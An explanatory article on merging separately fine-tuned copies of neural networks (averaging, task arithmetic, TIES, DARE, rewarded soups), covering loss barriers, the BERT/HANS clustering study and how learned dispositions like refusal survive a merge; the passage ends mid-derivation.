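# Merging separately trained copies of a model and what happens to their learned dispositions

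## How separately trained copies are merged

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a network's output for any given input. A large language model has billions of weights. Anyone who has such a model can copy it, train one copy on legal documents and the other on computer code, and get two networks of identical shape whose weights differ slightly at a great many positions. Because the positions match, it is easy to average each pair of weights and save the results as a third network. It is much less clear how that network will behave, since nothing in the design of neural networks guarantees that averaging two good networks produces one that is good at anything.

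The model from which the copies start is their common ancestor, written θ₀, with θ standing for a complete list of weights. In most experiments the ancestor has already been through pretraining, the long first phase in which a network learns from a very large and general body of text or images. Each copy then goes through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific set of data or rewards, and comes out with its own weights θᵢ. The difference

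τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

is the copy's task vector, a term that comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. The name suggests a skill, but the vector holds everything that the separate training changed, including any habits of tone or judgement that the copy picked up along with the task.

Merges are usually judged against joint training, in which one model learns from the pooled data of all the copies. Joint training generally gives better results, but it requires all the data in one place and a new training run, while merging requires only the finished weights.

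### The merging rules

Weight averaging takes the mean of the copies. For n copies,

θ = (θ₁ + … + θₙ)/n = θ₀ + (τ₁ + … + τₙ)/n.

The right-hand form follows because every θᵢ equals θ₀ + τᵢ, and it shows that a plain average applies each copy's changes at 1/n of their strength. Two copies can also be averaged unequally, as (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, where the mixing weight λ is the second copy's share. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) added a way of choosing which copies to average. Its "greedy soup" ranks the copies by accuracy on held-out data, then goes down the list and keeps a copy only if including it does not lower the averaged model's accuracy on that data.

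Task arithmetic frees the scale:

θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τₙ).

Here λ is a single multiplier for all the vectors and no longer the share given to one copy. Setting it to 1/n gives the plain average, setting it to 1 gives the full sum, and a negative λ subtracts the behaviour that a vector carries. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing values on held-out data.

Both rules treat every entry of a task vector alike. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, argued that this loses information in two ways. Most entries of a task vector are small and hardly matter to the copy that has them (keeping only the largest 20% left performance about where it was), yet in an average they dilute the large entries of other copies. And where two copies moved the same weight in opposite directions, the mean shrinks towards zero. Their method, TIES, has three steps:

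1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the k% of entries with the largest absolute size and set the others to zero.
2. Elect a sign. At each position, add up the trimmed entries. The sign of the sum becomes the sign of the merged entry.
3. Average what agrees. At each position, take the mean of those entries that have the elected sign. Zeros do not count, so an entry that only one copy has goes in at full size.

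Yadav and colleagues multiply the result by λ and add it to θ₀. When they have no held-out data for tuning, they keep 20% of the entries and set λ = 1.

DARE ("drop and rescale") thins the task vectors at random. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) set each entry to zero with probability p and divide the surviving entries by 1 − p. An entry τ therefore has the expected value p · 0 + (1 − p) · τ/(1 − p) = τ, and the expected output of a single linear layer is also unchanged. In the language models they tested, p could be as high as 0.9, and sometimes 0.99, with little loss in performance. Any other rule can then merge the thinned vectors. Thinning is meant to make conflicts between them rare, since at p = 0.9 two copies both keep an entry at a given position only one time in a hundred.

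### Three weights, worked through

Suppose a network has only three weights and two copies of it have the task vectors τ₁ = (0.8, −0.2, 0) and τ₂ = (−0.6, 0.1, 0.4). TIES keeps the two entries of each vector that are largest in magnitude.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in copy 1 (τ₁) | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Change in copy 2 (τ₂) | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.2 |
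| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| TIES, λ = 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Both copies changed the first weight a lot but in opposite directions, so averaging nearly cancels the two changes. TIES adds 0.8 and −0.6, gets a positive sum, and therefore keeps the full 0.8 and discards the −0.6. For the second weight, trimming has already removed copy 2's 0.1, so TIES keeps copy 1's −0.2. Only copy 2 has an entry for the third weight, so TIES uses the full 0.4, which averaging would have halved.

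DARE with p = 0.5, followed by averaging, gives the first weight one of four values with equal probability: 0.2 if both entries survive, 0.8 if only copy 1's does, −0.6 if only copy 2's does, and 0 if neither does. The mean of these values is 0.1, the same as the plain average. So DARE leaves the conflict in place on average, and chance decides the result for each weight.

None of the rules accounts for what a weight does. TIES resolves conflicts by size alone, so a copy with generally larger entries, perhaps because it trained for longer, determines more of the contested weights, regardless of the merit of what it learned. If the first weight governed how readily the model agrees with its user, the TIES merge would have copy 1's full tendency to agree and none of copy 2's.

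Yadav and colleagues compared the rules on real networks, using fixed, untuned settings. T5 is a family of text models, and ViT is a family of image models. The figures are average scores, in percent, across the copies' tasks.

| | T5-Base | T5-Large | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copies, each on its own task | 82.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 94.2 |
| Joint training | 83.6 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 |
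| TIES | 69.7 | 74.4 | 72.4 | 86.0 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.4 | 73.2 | 73.5 | 60.4 | 83.3 |
| Averaging | 65.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 79.6 |

TIES is the best merging method in three of the four columns, but the gap between merging and joint training matters more. Even the best merge in each column scores 7.5 to 16.5 points below joint training. These results all measure skills, and the copies had learned different ones.

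### Why the arithmetic works at all

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights very little. Yu and colleagues found that most changes stayed within 0.002. When changes are this small, the network's output shifts roughly in proportion to them, just as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. Adding two sets of changes together therefore roughly adds their effects.

To make this precise, let f(θ) be one output of the network for one fixed input, for instance the score it gives to a particular next word. Let g be the vector of first derivatives of f at the common ancestor and H the matrix of second derivatives. Adding the change λ(τ₁ + τ₂) gives, up to second order,

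f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + λ g·τ₁ + λ g·τ₂ + ½λ² τ₁ᵀHτ₁ + ½λ² τ₂ᵀHτ₂ + λ² τ₁ᵀHτ₂.

Every term except the last involves at most one copy. The last, the cross term τ₁ᵀHτ₂, is the interaction between the copies. If it were zero, one could predict the merged output exactly (to this order) by measuring the effect of each scaled task vector separately and adding the results. The cross term appears only when both vectors are in the same network, so testing the copies one at a time cannot reveal it. With n copies, there are n(n − 1)/2 such terms.

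This is interference in the strict sense. The word also covers any loss or distortion of one copy's behaviour caused by adding another copy's task vector, and some of that comes from the linear terms, without any curvature. For example, if copy 1 raised the score of a word and copy 2 lowered it, then g·τ₁ and g·τ₂ have opposite signs and cancel. A merge works well when each task vector has a large effect on the inputs its own copy trained on and almost none on the other copies' inputs.

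The expansion also explains why the scale matters. Halving λ halves the intended effects but quarters the cross term. Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P (2026) ran a test that shows this pattern in *Altair-Nidhogg*. They trained four specialist versions of a small model that answers multiple-choice questions, each with one extra skill, then merged them using task vectors measured from a plain fine-tune rather than from the original ancestor. Averaging the four (λ = 0.25) kept 52% of the skills' gains over the plain fine-tune and raised general accuracy by 1.7 points. The full sum (λ = 1) kept only 42% and lowered general accuracy by 9.0 points. TIES kept 64% with no measurable harm, while DARE did not prevent the full sum's losses. Joint training achieved 116% and 120% of the gains in two runs. These estimates are rough, because retraining one specialist with a different random seed moved the average's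 result by up to 8 points and the full sum's by up to 23.

The size of the cross terms in practice has to be found by experiment. When Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on eight image tasks, the task vectors were nearly perpendicular, and they suspected that this is why adding them does so little harm. (The vectors in the worked example are unusually opposed, with a cosine of about −0.83.) Adding pairs of vectors kept on average 98.9% of the separate copies' accuracy, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. The cross term can still be nonzero when the vectors are perpendicular, because H sits between them in the product and can couple weights that the two copies changed separately.

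Linearity only partly explains why merging works. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced fine-tuned CLIP models with their linear approximations and then added the task vectors. Accuracy on the added tasks dropped significantly, so the nonlinear part of the network also contributes something useful. The linearised models started with lower accuracy but kept a larger share of it after merging, which fits the idea that merges lose accuracy through the cross terms.

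Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a standard upper bound on the damage from averaging two trained copies. The average's loss, the error that training minimises, exceeds the mean of the two copies' losses by at most (K/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where K limits how sharply the loss can curve. Since θ₁ − θ₂ = τ₁ − τ₂, the bound is small when both copies stay near their ancestor, and it grows with the square of the distance between them. Long separate training therefore makes merging riskier. Yu and colleagues report that after continued pretraining the changes reached about 0.03, some fifteen times the usual size, and DARE stopped working.

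Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Parameters to Behaviors*, a survey of more than 150 papers, that current theory cannot yet predict when a merge will succeed. Khan and colleagues derived ten predictions from the published theories and wrote them down in advance. One held, one held in part, seven failed and one could not be tested.

### Why the copies need a common ancestor

Two networks that start from different random weights usually cannot be averaged, even if they learn the same task equally well, because the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary.

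Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that computes a different one. This can happen in a network with only two hidden units (the intermediate elements between input and output). Each unit multiplies the input x by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is the sum of the two. With weights 1 and −1, the network computes the absolute value of x. With weights −1 and 1, it computes the same function, because the units have only swapped places. Averaging the two networks' weights gives 0 and 0, so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

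The n units in a layer can be arranged in n! orders without changing the function the network computes, so a network with k such layers has (n!)^k equivalent arrangements. Training from a random start arrives at one of them by chance. Fine-tuning from a common ancestor mostly leaves the units in their existing roles, so position 5,000 in one copy still corresponds to position 5,000 in the other. The shared training can be short. *Model Merging*, a 2025 conference tutorial by Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone, describes experiments in which two training runs share only their early steps, yet their weights can still be averaged at the end.

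Reordering the units of one network to match those of another before averaging can sometimes repair the mismatch. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) used this method to join two independently trained image classifiers with no rise in error anywhere on the straight line between their weights. They also give a counterexample in which reordering is not enough. A common ancestor doesn't guarantee a successful merge either, since copies of one model can end up separated by a loss barrier, a stretch of high error along that line.

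### From soups to routine use

Averaging weights is older than deep learning. Raffel and colleagues trace it to work from 1988 and 1992 on averaging the successive steps of a single optimisation run, and to a 1996 paper by Utans that averaged several networks instead of running them all and pooling their answers. By 2022, researchers could start from large pretrained models. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP 72 times on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, with different training settings each time. Their greedy soup, an average of selected copies, reached 81.03% accuracy, against 80.38% for the best single copy. Averaging all 72 gave 79.97%, slightly worse than the best copy on ImageNet but better on altered versions of the test (51.45% against 47.83%).

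All 72 copies had learned the same task. Task arithmetic, which appeared in December 2022 and at ICLR 2023, extended the approach to copies trained on different tasks. TIES and DARE followed within a year.

By 2026, merging is a common step in building language models, usually in its mildest form, which combines snapshots (checkpoints) of a single training run. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a released base model that is a weighted average of its training run's last six checkpoints. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), averaging recent checkpoints added 2 to 4 points across twelve benchmarks while the learning rate (the size of the training steps) stayed constant, and less once it began to fall. *Limite 1B* (2026) averages three parallel runs that started from the same checkpoint but used different data orders and learning rates. The average scored higher than each of the three on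 a mathematics test.

Merging does not always help. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that its developers tried several checkpoint merges, found none that was better across the board, and released the unmerged model. More elaborate merging rules do not always help either. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), which merges 25 checkpoints of one run, the best version of TIES did worse than both DARE and the last checkpoint alone. This may be because TIES is designed to resolve conflicts between copies trained on different tasks, and checkpoints of one run have few such conflicts.

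Merging specialists that learned different things is the harder case, and the one that matters for what follows. Raffel and colleagues cite Command A, a commercial model from Cohere, as a successful merge of copies trained for different tasks and languages. On-policy distillation is a rival method, which DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 use to combine or recover capabilities, according to Cai and colleagues. The new model writes its own text and is trained to match the probabilities a specialist model gives for each word. Distillation therefore works on the models' outputs, while merging does arithmetic on their weights. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026) point out in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* that arithmetic on weights comes with few guarantees about the outputs.

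### Dispositions and how much of them survives

Nearly all the figures so far are accuracies. They measure skills, where answers are right or wrong and ideally nothing any copy learned would be lost. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, such as refusing harmful requests or flattering the user. Unlike skills in law and programming, two dispositions can be incompatible, since a model cannot both refuse a request and comply with it.

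Researchers measure dispositions in three main ways. They can give the model a questionnaire, often one written for people, and have it rate its agreement with statements such as "I am easily irritated". This is easy to do, but it records how the model describes itself, which may differ from how it behaves. They can also ask it open questions and have a person, or more often another language model, score the answers for the trait. This comes closer to measuring behaviour, but the judge can make mistakes. Finally, they can count how often the model does something. The refusal rate, for example, is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. It means little without a second test on harmless requests, because a model that declines everything gets a perfect score.

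All three record behaviour on a test. Values, meaning what a system would pursue or protect in untried situations, are a further inference, and the merging methods were not developed with them in mind. The early papers contain little even on dispositions. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on toxic internet comments, which raised the share of its output that an automatic classifier marked as toxic from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the ancestor lowered the share to 0.8%. One of the four specialists of Khan and colleagues had learned to disregard misleading instructions planted in a text, which is at least close to a disposition. A merge halfway between the plain fine-tune and this specialist kept 33% of the gain, while the halfway merges for the other three specialists kept between 75% and 83%. This is only a hint, since it comes from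 106 test items and a single training run, but it does show that half of a task vector need not produce half of the behaviour.

The basic measure of survival is retention, which is the strength of a behaviour in the merged model divided by its strength in the copy that had it. If someone merged the toxic GPT-2 with a harmless copy and 30% of the output was toxic, retention would be 30/57, or 0.53. Since 4.8% of the ancestor's output was already toxic, one could instead count only the excess over this baseline, which would make retention (30 − 4.8)/(57 − 4.8), or 0.48. Khan and colleagues use a baseline in this way, so their percentages are not comparable with simple ratios. The choice of method matters much more when the ancestor already shows the behaviour strongly. On the eight image tasks of Ilharco and colleagues, the largest CLIP model scored 64.8% before any fine-tuning and its fine-tuned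 copies averaged 94.0%, so a merge that had lost everything the copies learned would still have a simple retention of about 0.69.

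## Copies that learned different rules from the same data

Measuring retention requires knowing what each copy learned before the merge, which may not be clear from test scores. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times on the same data. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting values of a small output layer added on top. On ordinary test questions, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. But on one set of specially constructed questions, their scores ranged from 5% to 55%.

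Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined what happens when the weights of these copies are averaged. They found copies of one ancestor, trained on one dataset, that were hard to average, apparently because they had learned different rules. This is an early result on a model that is tiny by current standards. The tests measured how the copies read sentences, and the result has no bearing on values.

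### How the HANS test separates the rules

The training data, MNLI, consists of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A copy can score well without working out who did what to whom if it uses a shortcut, which is to answer that the second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first.

HANS is a set of sentence pairs that tests whether a model relies on shortcuts of this kind. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains all the words of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it. A copy that relies on word overlap gets this pair wrong, while one that uses sentence structure can get it right. HANS also includes pairs on which the shortcut gives the correct answer, so a model cannot pass by always answering "does not follow", and random guessing scores 50%.

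The 5% to 55% range comes from the word-overlap pairs. A second part of HANS tests a more grammatical shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies every complete clause inside it. A copy with this habit concludes from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept. A model needs some grasp of where clauses begin and end to make that mistake consistently.

### Barrier height and the convexity gap

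Let L(θ) be the loss of a model with weights θ. The height of the loss barrier between two copies is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between them exceeds a weighted mean of their own losses:

BH(θ₁, θ₂) = max over λ of [ L((1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂) − (1 − λ)L(θ₁) − λL(θ₂) ].

Here λ is the second copy's share, from 0 to 1. In the paper, the coefficient is the first copy's share, but the maximum is the same. A height of zero means no mixture of the two does worse than their weighted mean.

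This measure can miss a bump between two dips. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points along the line is 0.50, 0.40, 0.48, 0.40 and 0.50. The barrier height is zero because no point lies above the endpoints. Juneja and colleagues therefore use the convexity gap, which is the greatest barrier height between any two points on the line. In this example it is 0.48 − 0.40 = 0.08, between the second and fourth points.

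They computed the gap for every pair of the 100 copies, testing mixtures at steps of one tenth on 512 examples. They then grouped the copies so that gaps were small within groups and large between them, which produced clusters of 88 and 12 copies. The 12 behaved as if word order did not matter. They averaged 9.6% accuracy on the word-overlap pairs, compared with 30.1% for the larger cluster.

The paper calls copies that do well on these pairs "generalizing", but 30.1% is far below chance. Copies in the larger cluster also tended to rely on the clause shortcut, which the bag-of-words copies more often avoided. So the split is more between two kinds of shortcut, one of which requires grammar, than between a right rule and a wrong one.

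### Within a cluster and between clusters

Juneja and colleagues measured loss and accuracy along the lines between copies, using the five with the best word-overlap scores and the five with the worst. Lines between two copies of the same kind had no substantial loss barrier, and the mixtures often had lower loss on MNLI than either endpoint. Between two bag-of-words copies, the loss on HANS also fell noticeably towards the middle, though accuracy did not consistently rise. Between copies of different kinds, MNLI loss rose to a peak and accuracy dropped. The paper shows these curves only as plots, so it is hard to say exactly how much such a merge hurts performance.

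The loss peaked on the ordinary task, which both copies did well, with no matching peak on HANS. Merging copies from different clusters therefore damages the skill they share, and does not simply leave the merged model following one of the two rules.

When three or more copies are merged, their average can have a higher loss even if every pair is well connected. With three copies, for example, the average lies inside the triangle they form, not on its edges. Small central barriers of this kind appeared even among copies from the same cluster.

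They also checked other explanations. The mismatch of units described in the previous section does not seem to be the cause, since they applied the matching method from *Git Re-Basin* and found the copies already aligned. The sharpness of the loss surface around each copy was a poor predictor of HANS scores. But plain distance between the weights also separated the copies very well, and they leave open whether distance is the more basic property. If it is, that would fit the bound in the previous section, which also depends on distance.

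The same method gave weaker results on two more tasks. In QQP, the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, and the diagnostic test, PAWS-QQP, uses questions with scrambled word order. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is acceptable English, and the diagnostic test uses sentences from linguistics papers that the training data did not cover. The table gives cluster averages; higher is better on all three measures.

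| Task and measure | Ordinary test, larger cluster | Ordinary test, smaller cluster | Diagnostic test, larger cluster | Diagnostic test, smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 0.844 | 0.839 | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| QQP (F1 score) | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA (Matthews correlation) | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

On QQP the clusters' diagnostic scores barely differ, and the ordinary test separates the clusters more cleanly than the diagnostic test does, so they may reflect general quality as much as a rule. On CoLA the smaller cluster is a single copy out of 48, so although it did better than all the others on unfamiliar sentences, that result is only suggestive. The evidence that barriers mark different rules comes mainly from MNLI.

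Even there, the clusters don't match the HANS scores perfectly. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes sorting the 100 copies by HANS score as essentially equivalent to sorting them by connectivity. But the original paper attributes only some of the low HANS scores to cluster membership, and it notes that copies near the edge of the larger cluster behave a little more like the bag-of-words copies.

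### Curved paths still join the clusters

A curved path of low loss can still connect two copies that have a barrier on the straight line between them. Juneja and colleagues easily found such paths from one cluster to the other, with nearly constant loss on ordinary data. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) reports that simple quadratic curves, but not straight lines, connected models that relied on different mechanisms. It conjectures that the lack of a low-loss straight path is a sign of different mechanisms.

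Curved paths are of little help for merging, because averaging always gives a point on the straight line between the models, and finding a curve requires further training on data. Along the curves in the BERT experiment, scores on the ordinary test stayed constant, but loss peaked on the word-overlap pairs, which distinguished the clusters. The models on those curves were therefore not a compromise between the two rules.

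### Equal scores and unequal dispositions

Relying on word overlap is a disposition only in a weak sense, but the same problem arises with dispositions such as refusing harmful requests. Suppose that two copies each refuse 98% of the harmful requests on a test. One may react to alarming words while the other responds to what the request would bring about, and their scores would not reveal the difference. A harmful request in bland language could reveal it, as could a harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer program. McCoy and colleagues could see the difference between their copies only because someone had already guessed the shortcut and built HANS to expose it.

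The convexity gap may help when nobody has made that guess. Gaps computed on the training data alone also predicted the word-overlap scores, so a large gap between two copies with equal results is a reason to look for a difference in how they generalise. A small gap is much less informative, because copies can merge well and still differ a great deal in the disposition of interest. The 88 copies in the larger cluster, for example, had a standard deviation of 11 points on the word-overlap pairs.

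More training does not reliably bring copies into the same cluster. On QQP, copies near the edge of the smaller cluster sometimes moved into the larger one as fine-tuning continued, but copies near the centre of the smaller cluster became more firmly settled there.

### What predicts a good merge

Computing a convexity gap requires building and testing a series of merges. Several papers from 2026 describe attempts to predict the outcome of a merge from the copies alone. They mostly cover copies that learned different tasks, and they measure accuracy, so their results concern skills rather than dispositions.

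The most systematic attempt to predict the accuracy of merged models is *Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned CLIP on 20 image tasks, merged all 190 pairs with five methods, and fitted a weighted sum of 28 measurements to the results. On pairs that included a task left out of the fitting, predicted and actual accuracy correlated at 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the method and model size, so the predictions accounted for between a fifth and a half of the variation.

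The most useful measurements compared gradients, the weight changes that would most quickly reduce each copy's loss, which Zhou and colleagues estimated from ten examples per task. Copies whose gradients were further apart merged worse, and removing all gradient measurements lowered the correlation by 0.15 on one model and 0.13 on the other. Removing the measurements of overlap between the main directions in which the task vectors act lowered it by 0.05 and 0.01. Greater overlap went with better merges, which seems to conflict with Ilharco and colleagues' suggestion that merging works because task vectors are nearly perpendicular. Simple comparisons of whole task vectors, such as their distance and angle, added only about 0.01.

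Results from language models are partly different. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged all 28 pairs of eight fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-3B. Neither the angle between task vectors nor the share of weights with conflicting signs was significantly related to the loss of accuracy. The similarity of the copies' hidden states, the intermediate values a network computes for an input, was significantly related to it for four of five merging methods. The p-values were between 0.001 and 0.006, which for 28 pairs correspond to correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. But with so few pairs, a correlation weaker than about 0.37 would not have been significant, so conflicts between weights could still play a modest role.

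Researchers also disagree about whether mergeability is a property of one copy or of a pair. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of adapters for small language models, each to correct a single factual error, and merged them in random groups. Corrections survived best when the original model had already been close to the right answer. The size of an adapter's weights hardly mattered (a rank correlation of 0.10). The most robust adapters kept their accuracy whichever partners they had, so the researchers concluded that mergeability belongs mainly to the single copy. But they had chosen those adapters for surviving every earlier merge, so some of this stability comes from the selection. Zhou and colleagues found that the outcome depends on both the partner and the merging method.

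If the result about prior knowledge extends to dispositions, a merge would best preserve tendencies that the common ancestor already partly had, and would tend to lose what was most novel in a copy's separate training. None of these studies tested this.

So far, theory has produced more limits than predictions. Cao and colleagues proved one limit using simple geometry. If two copies' hidden states for the same inputs are typically a distance Δ apart, no merged model's hidden states can be closer than Δ/2 to both. They also show that some weighted average comes reasonably close to this limit, but their proof assumes that every average of the copies has low loss, which was not true between the BERT clusters. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, bound the merged model's error using two terms. Longer fine-tuning shrinks the first, which reflects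 how well the copies fit their data, and increases the second, which reflects how badly the merged model carries over to new data. Merges should therefore improve and then get worse as the copies train, a pattern they confirmed on image models.

### Whether the 2022 result holds for current language models

No one appears to have repeated the experiment on a current large language model. A proper test would need many copies fine-tuned on the same data, a diagnostic test on which the copies behave differently, and measurements of models along the straight lines between their weights. The existing evidence covers parts of this and is mixed.

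Some of the doubt comes from the 2022 paper itself. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, did much better on the word-overlap pairs. Its copies formed no clear clusters, although the barriers between them were of similar size. Training BERT's output layer before the rest of the network shrank the gaps and largely removed the clusters. Better pretraining, or a gentler start to fine-tuning, may steer all copies towards the same rule. More generally, Song and Zheng suggest that many failures of straight-line averaging are correctable statistical artefacts rather than real incompatibilities.

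*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) suggests the opposite. It compared runs that fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a small language model, on mathematical word problems, with one run slightly disturbed. Runs that started from later pretraining checkpoints had higher loss barriers between them, so longer pretraining does not always bring copies closer together. However, these barriers do not establish that the runs had learned different rules.

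The nearest test on recent models found almost no barriers. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained 18 language models on nine behaviours, including answering in a given language, persona or format. They kept the models' weights fixed and learned one small vector per layer to add to the hidden states. They trained each behaviour several times with different random seeds and tested five points on the line between two results. At the worst point, a median of 99% of the behaviour's gain remained. Points on the line also retained the behaviour when one vector came from a model's own French, German or Spanish answers and the other from outside translations.

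Behaviours like these are closer to dispositions than sentence pairs are. But a single vector per layer leaves much less room for different solutions than a full set of weights, and the experiment measured how well the models showed the trained behaviour, not whether two runs would behave differently in unfamiliar situations. Gröger and colleagues could typically turn a vector by up to 50° and keep half of its effect, but only by up to 26° when they turned it towards the vector for a different trait. The average of two perpendicular vectors of equal length lies 45° from each.

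Khan and colleagues worked with full weights in their small multiple-choice model. They found a barrier of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy between one pair of runs of the same recipe and none between another pair. The runs in the first pair disagreed on 8.3% of the questions, and their midpoint disagreed with each of them on between 4% and 5%, so it behaved like something in between. This is reassuring about the average, but it does not show that the runs had learned the same rule, since the 100 BERT copies also disagreed with one another on only 6.9% of ordinary questions.

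## Copies trained to satisfy different preferences

The BERT copies came to differ by chance, but developers can also make copies differ on purpose by training each one with a different reward function. A reward function scores each output, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. For language models, the score usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

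Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed merging such copies to serve people who want different things. For example, one reader may want a summary that leaves nothing out, and another may want one without errors. Developers normally set the balance between such preferences before training. With a rewarded soup, they start from a common ancestor and train one copy on each reward, which scores the copy's behaviour rather than its values. They then set the balance after training by choosing the mixing weight.

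### Merging against training on the mixed reward

When two rewards conflict, no single model is best, but a model can still be on the Pareto front, meaning that no other available model scores higher on one reward without scoring lower on the other. If three models score (7, 3), (5, 5) and (4, 4), the first two are on the front and the third is not, because the second scores higher on both rewards.

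The standard way to trace the front is joint training on a mixed reward, (1 − μ)R₁ + μR₂, where μ is the weight on the second reward. Each value of μ needs its own training run. A rewarded soup needs only two runs, because each mixing weight λ (here the second copy's share) gives another model without further training. For this to work, the merge must score at least as high on each reward as the weighted mean of the two copies' scores. This is the condition of having no loss barrier, applied to each reward separately. The merges must also lie on the front. The true front is unknown, so Rame and colleagues compared the merges with jointly trained models.

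Rame and colleagues trained adapters for LLaMA-7B, an instruction-following language model, to write one-sentence summaries of Reuters news. One reward scored completeness and the other faithfulness to the article. On both rewards, the merged models scored higher than the weighted means of the separate copies' scores. To compare fronts, they measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. Joint training did slightly better on the news summaries, with 0.340 against 0.367 for merging, while merging did slightly better on Reddit posts, with 1.176 against 1.186.

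Another experiment used a network that writes captions for photographs. BLEU-1 rewards captions whose words also occur in human captions, while ROUGE rewards captions that cover more of what the human captions contain. Training on BLEU-1 alone lowered the ROUGE score somewhat. Merging and joint training produced fronts with the same area, 0.140.

These rewards differ but are not opposites. Merging did worse than joint training when one of the captioning rewards was METEOR, which tended to lower the other scores. It also did worse on an image generator with three rewards, two for visual appeal and one for avoiding unsafe images, because the safety detector tended to give poor-quality images higher scores. Rame and colleagues expect the method to be weak when rewards are fully antagonistic, since such rewards drive the copies further apart. A partial remedy is to train one more model on an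 equal mix of the rewards and merge each copy with it. In the captioning experiment, this gave a better Pareto front than merging the two copies directly.

### When a weighted average is the right compromise

Rame and colleagues also worked out a simple case in which merging is exactly right. Suppose each reward falls off with the square of the distance from its own copy's weights:

Rᵢ(θ) = cᵢ − ηᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖².

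Here cᵢ is the highest possible reward, which copy i has reached, and ηᵢ sets how quickly the reward drops as the weights move away. If the rewards have importance μᵢ, the best model maximises Σμᵢ Rᵢ(θ). At the maximum the derivative is zero,

−2 Σμᵢηᵢ(θ − θᵢ) = 0,

and solving for θ gives

θ* = Σμᵢηᵢθᵢ / Σμᵢηᵢ.

This is a weighted average of the copies, so the best possible compromise is a merge in which each copy's weight is proportional to μᵢηᵢ rather than μᵢ alone.

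Take a network with a single weight, two copies at 0 and 10, η₁ = 1 and η₂ = 4, both c equal to zero, and equal importance. The best point is

θ* = (½ · 1 · 0 + ½ · 4 · 10) / (½ · 1 + ½ · 4) = 20 / 2.5 = 8,

with a score of −½(1 · 8² + 4 · 2²) = −40. The midpoint, 5, scores −½(1 · 5² + 4 · 5²) = −62.5. Equal importance therefore calls for an 80% share for the second copy, because its reward suffers more from every step away. Nobody knows the η values of a real network, so in practice one tries several mixing weights on held-out examples. In the captioning experiment, simply setting λ = μ was close to the best choice.

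The same formula explains why merges so easily beat the weighted mean. If the copies are a distance d apart, each reward falls by ηd² at the other copy's weights but only by η(d/2)², a quarter as much, at the midpoint. The midpoint therefore preserves three quarters of the difference in each reward between the two copies, even though no setting of the weights fully satisfies both. A merge can score well on both rewards just because rewards are flat near their peaks.

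The result no longer holds when the rewards curve differently in different directions. Each weight then has its own pair of η values and needs its own mixing share, but a weighted average applies one share to all of them. Suppose the copies trained on rewards 1 and 2 have weights (0, 0) and (10, 10). Reward 1 has η = 1 for the first weight and 4 for the second, while reward 2 has η = 4 for the first and 1 for the second. If the two rewards are equally important, the best model is (8, 2), which scores −80. Every merge lies on the line between the copies, and the best of them, (5, 5), scores −125.

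Rame and colleagues proved a limit on this shortfall. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' η values for the same weight, and suppose that each reward loses the same amount Δ at the other copy's weights. For equal importance, their bound simplifies to

(Δ/4) · ((M − 1)/(M + 1))².

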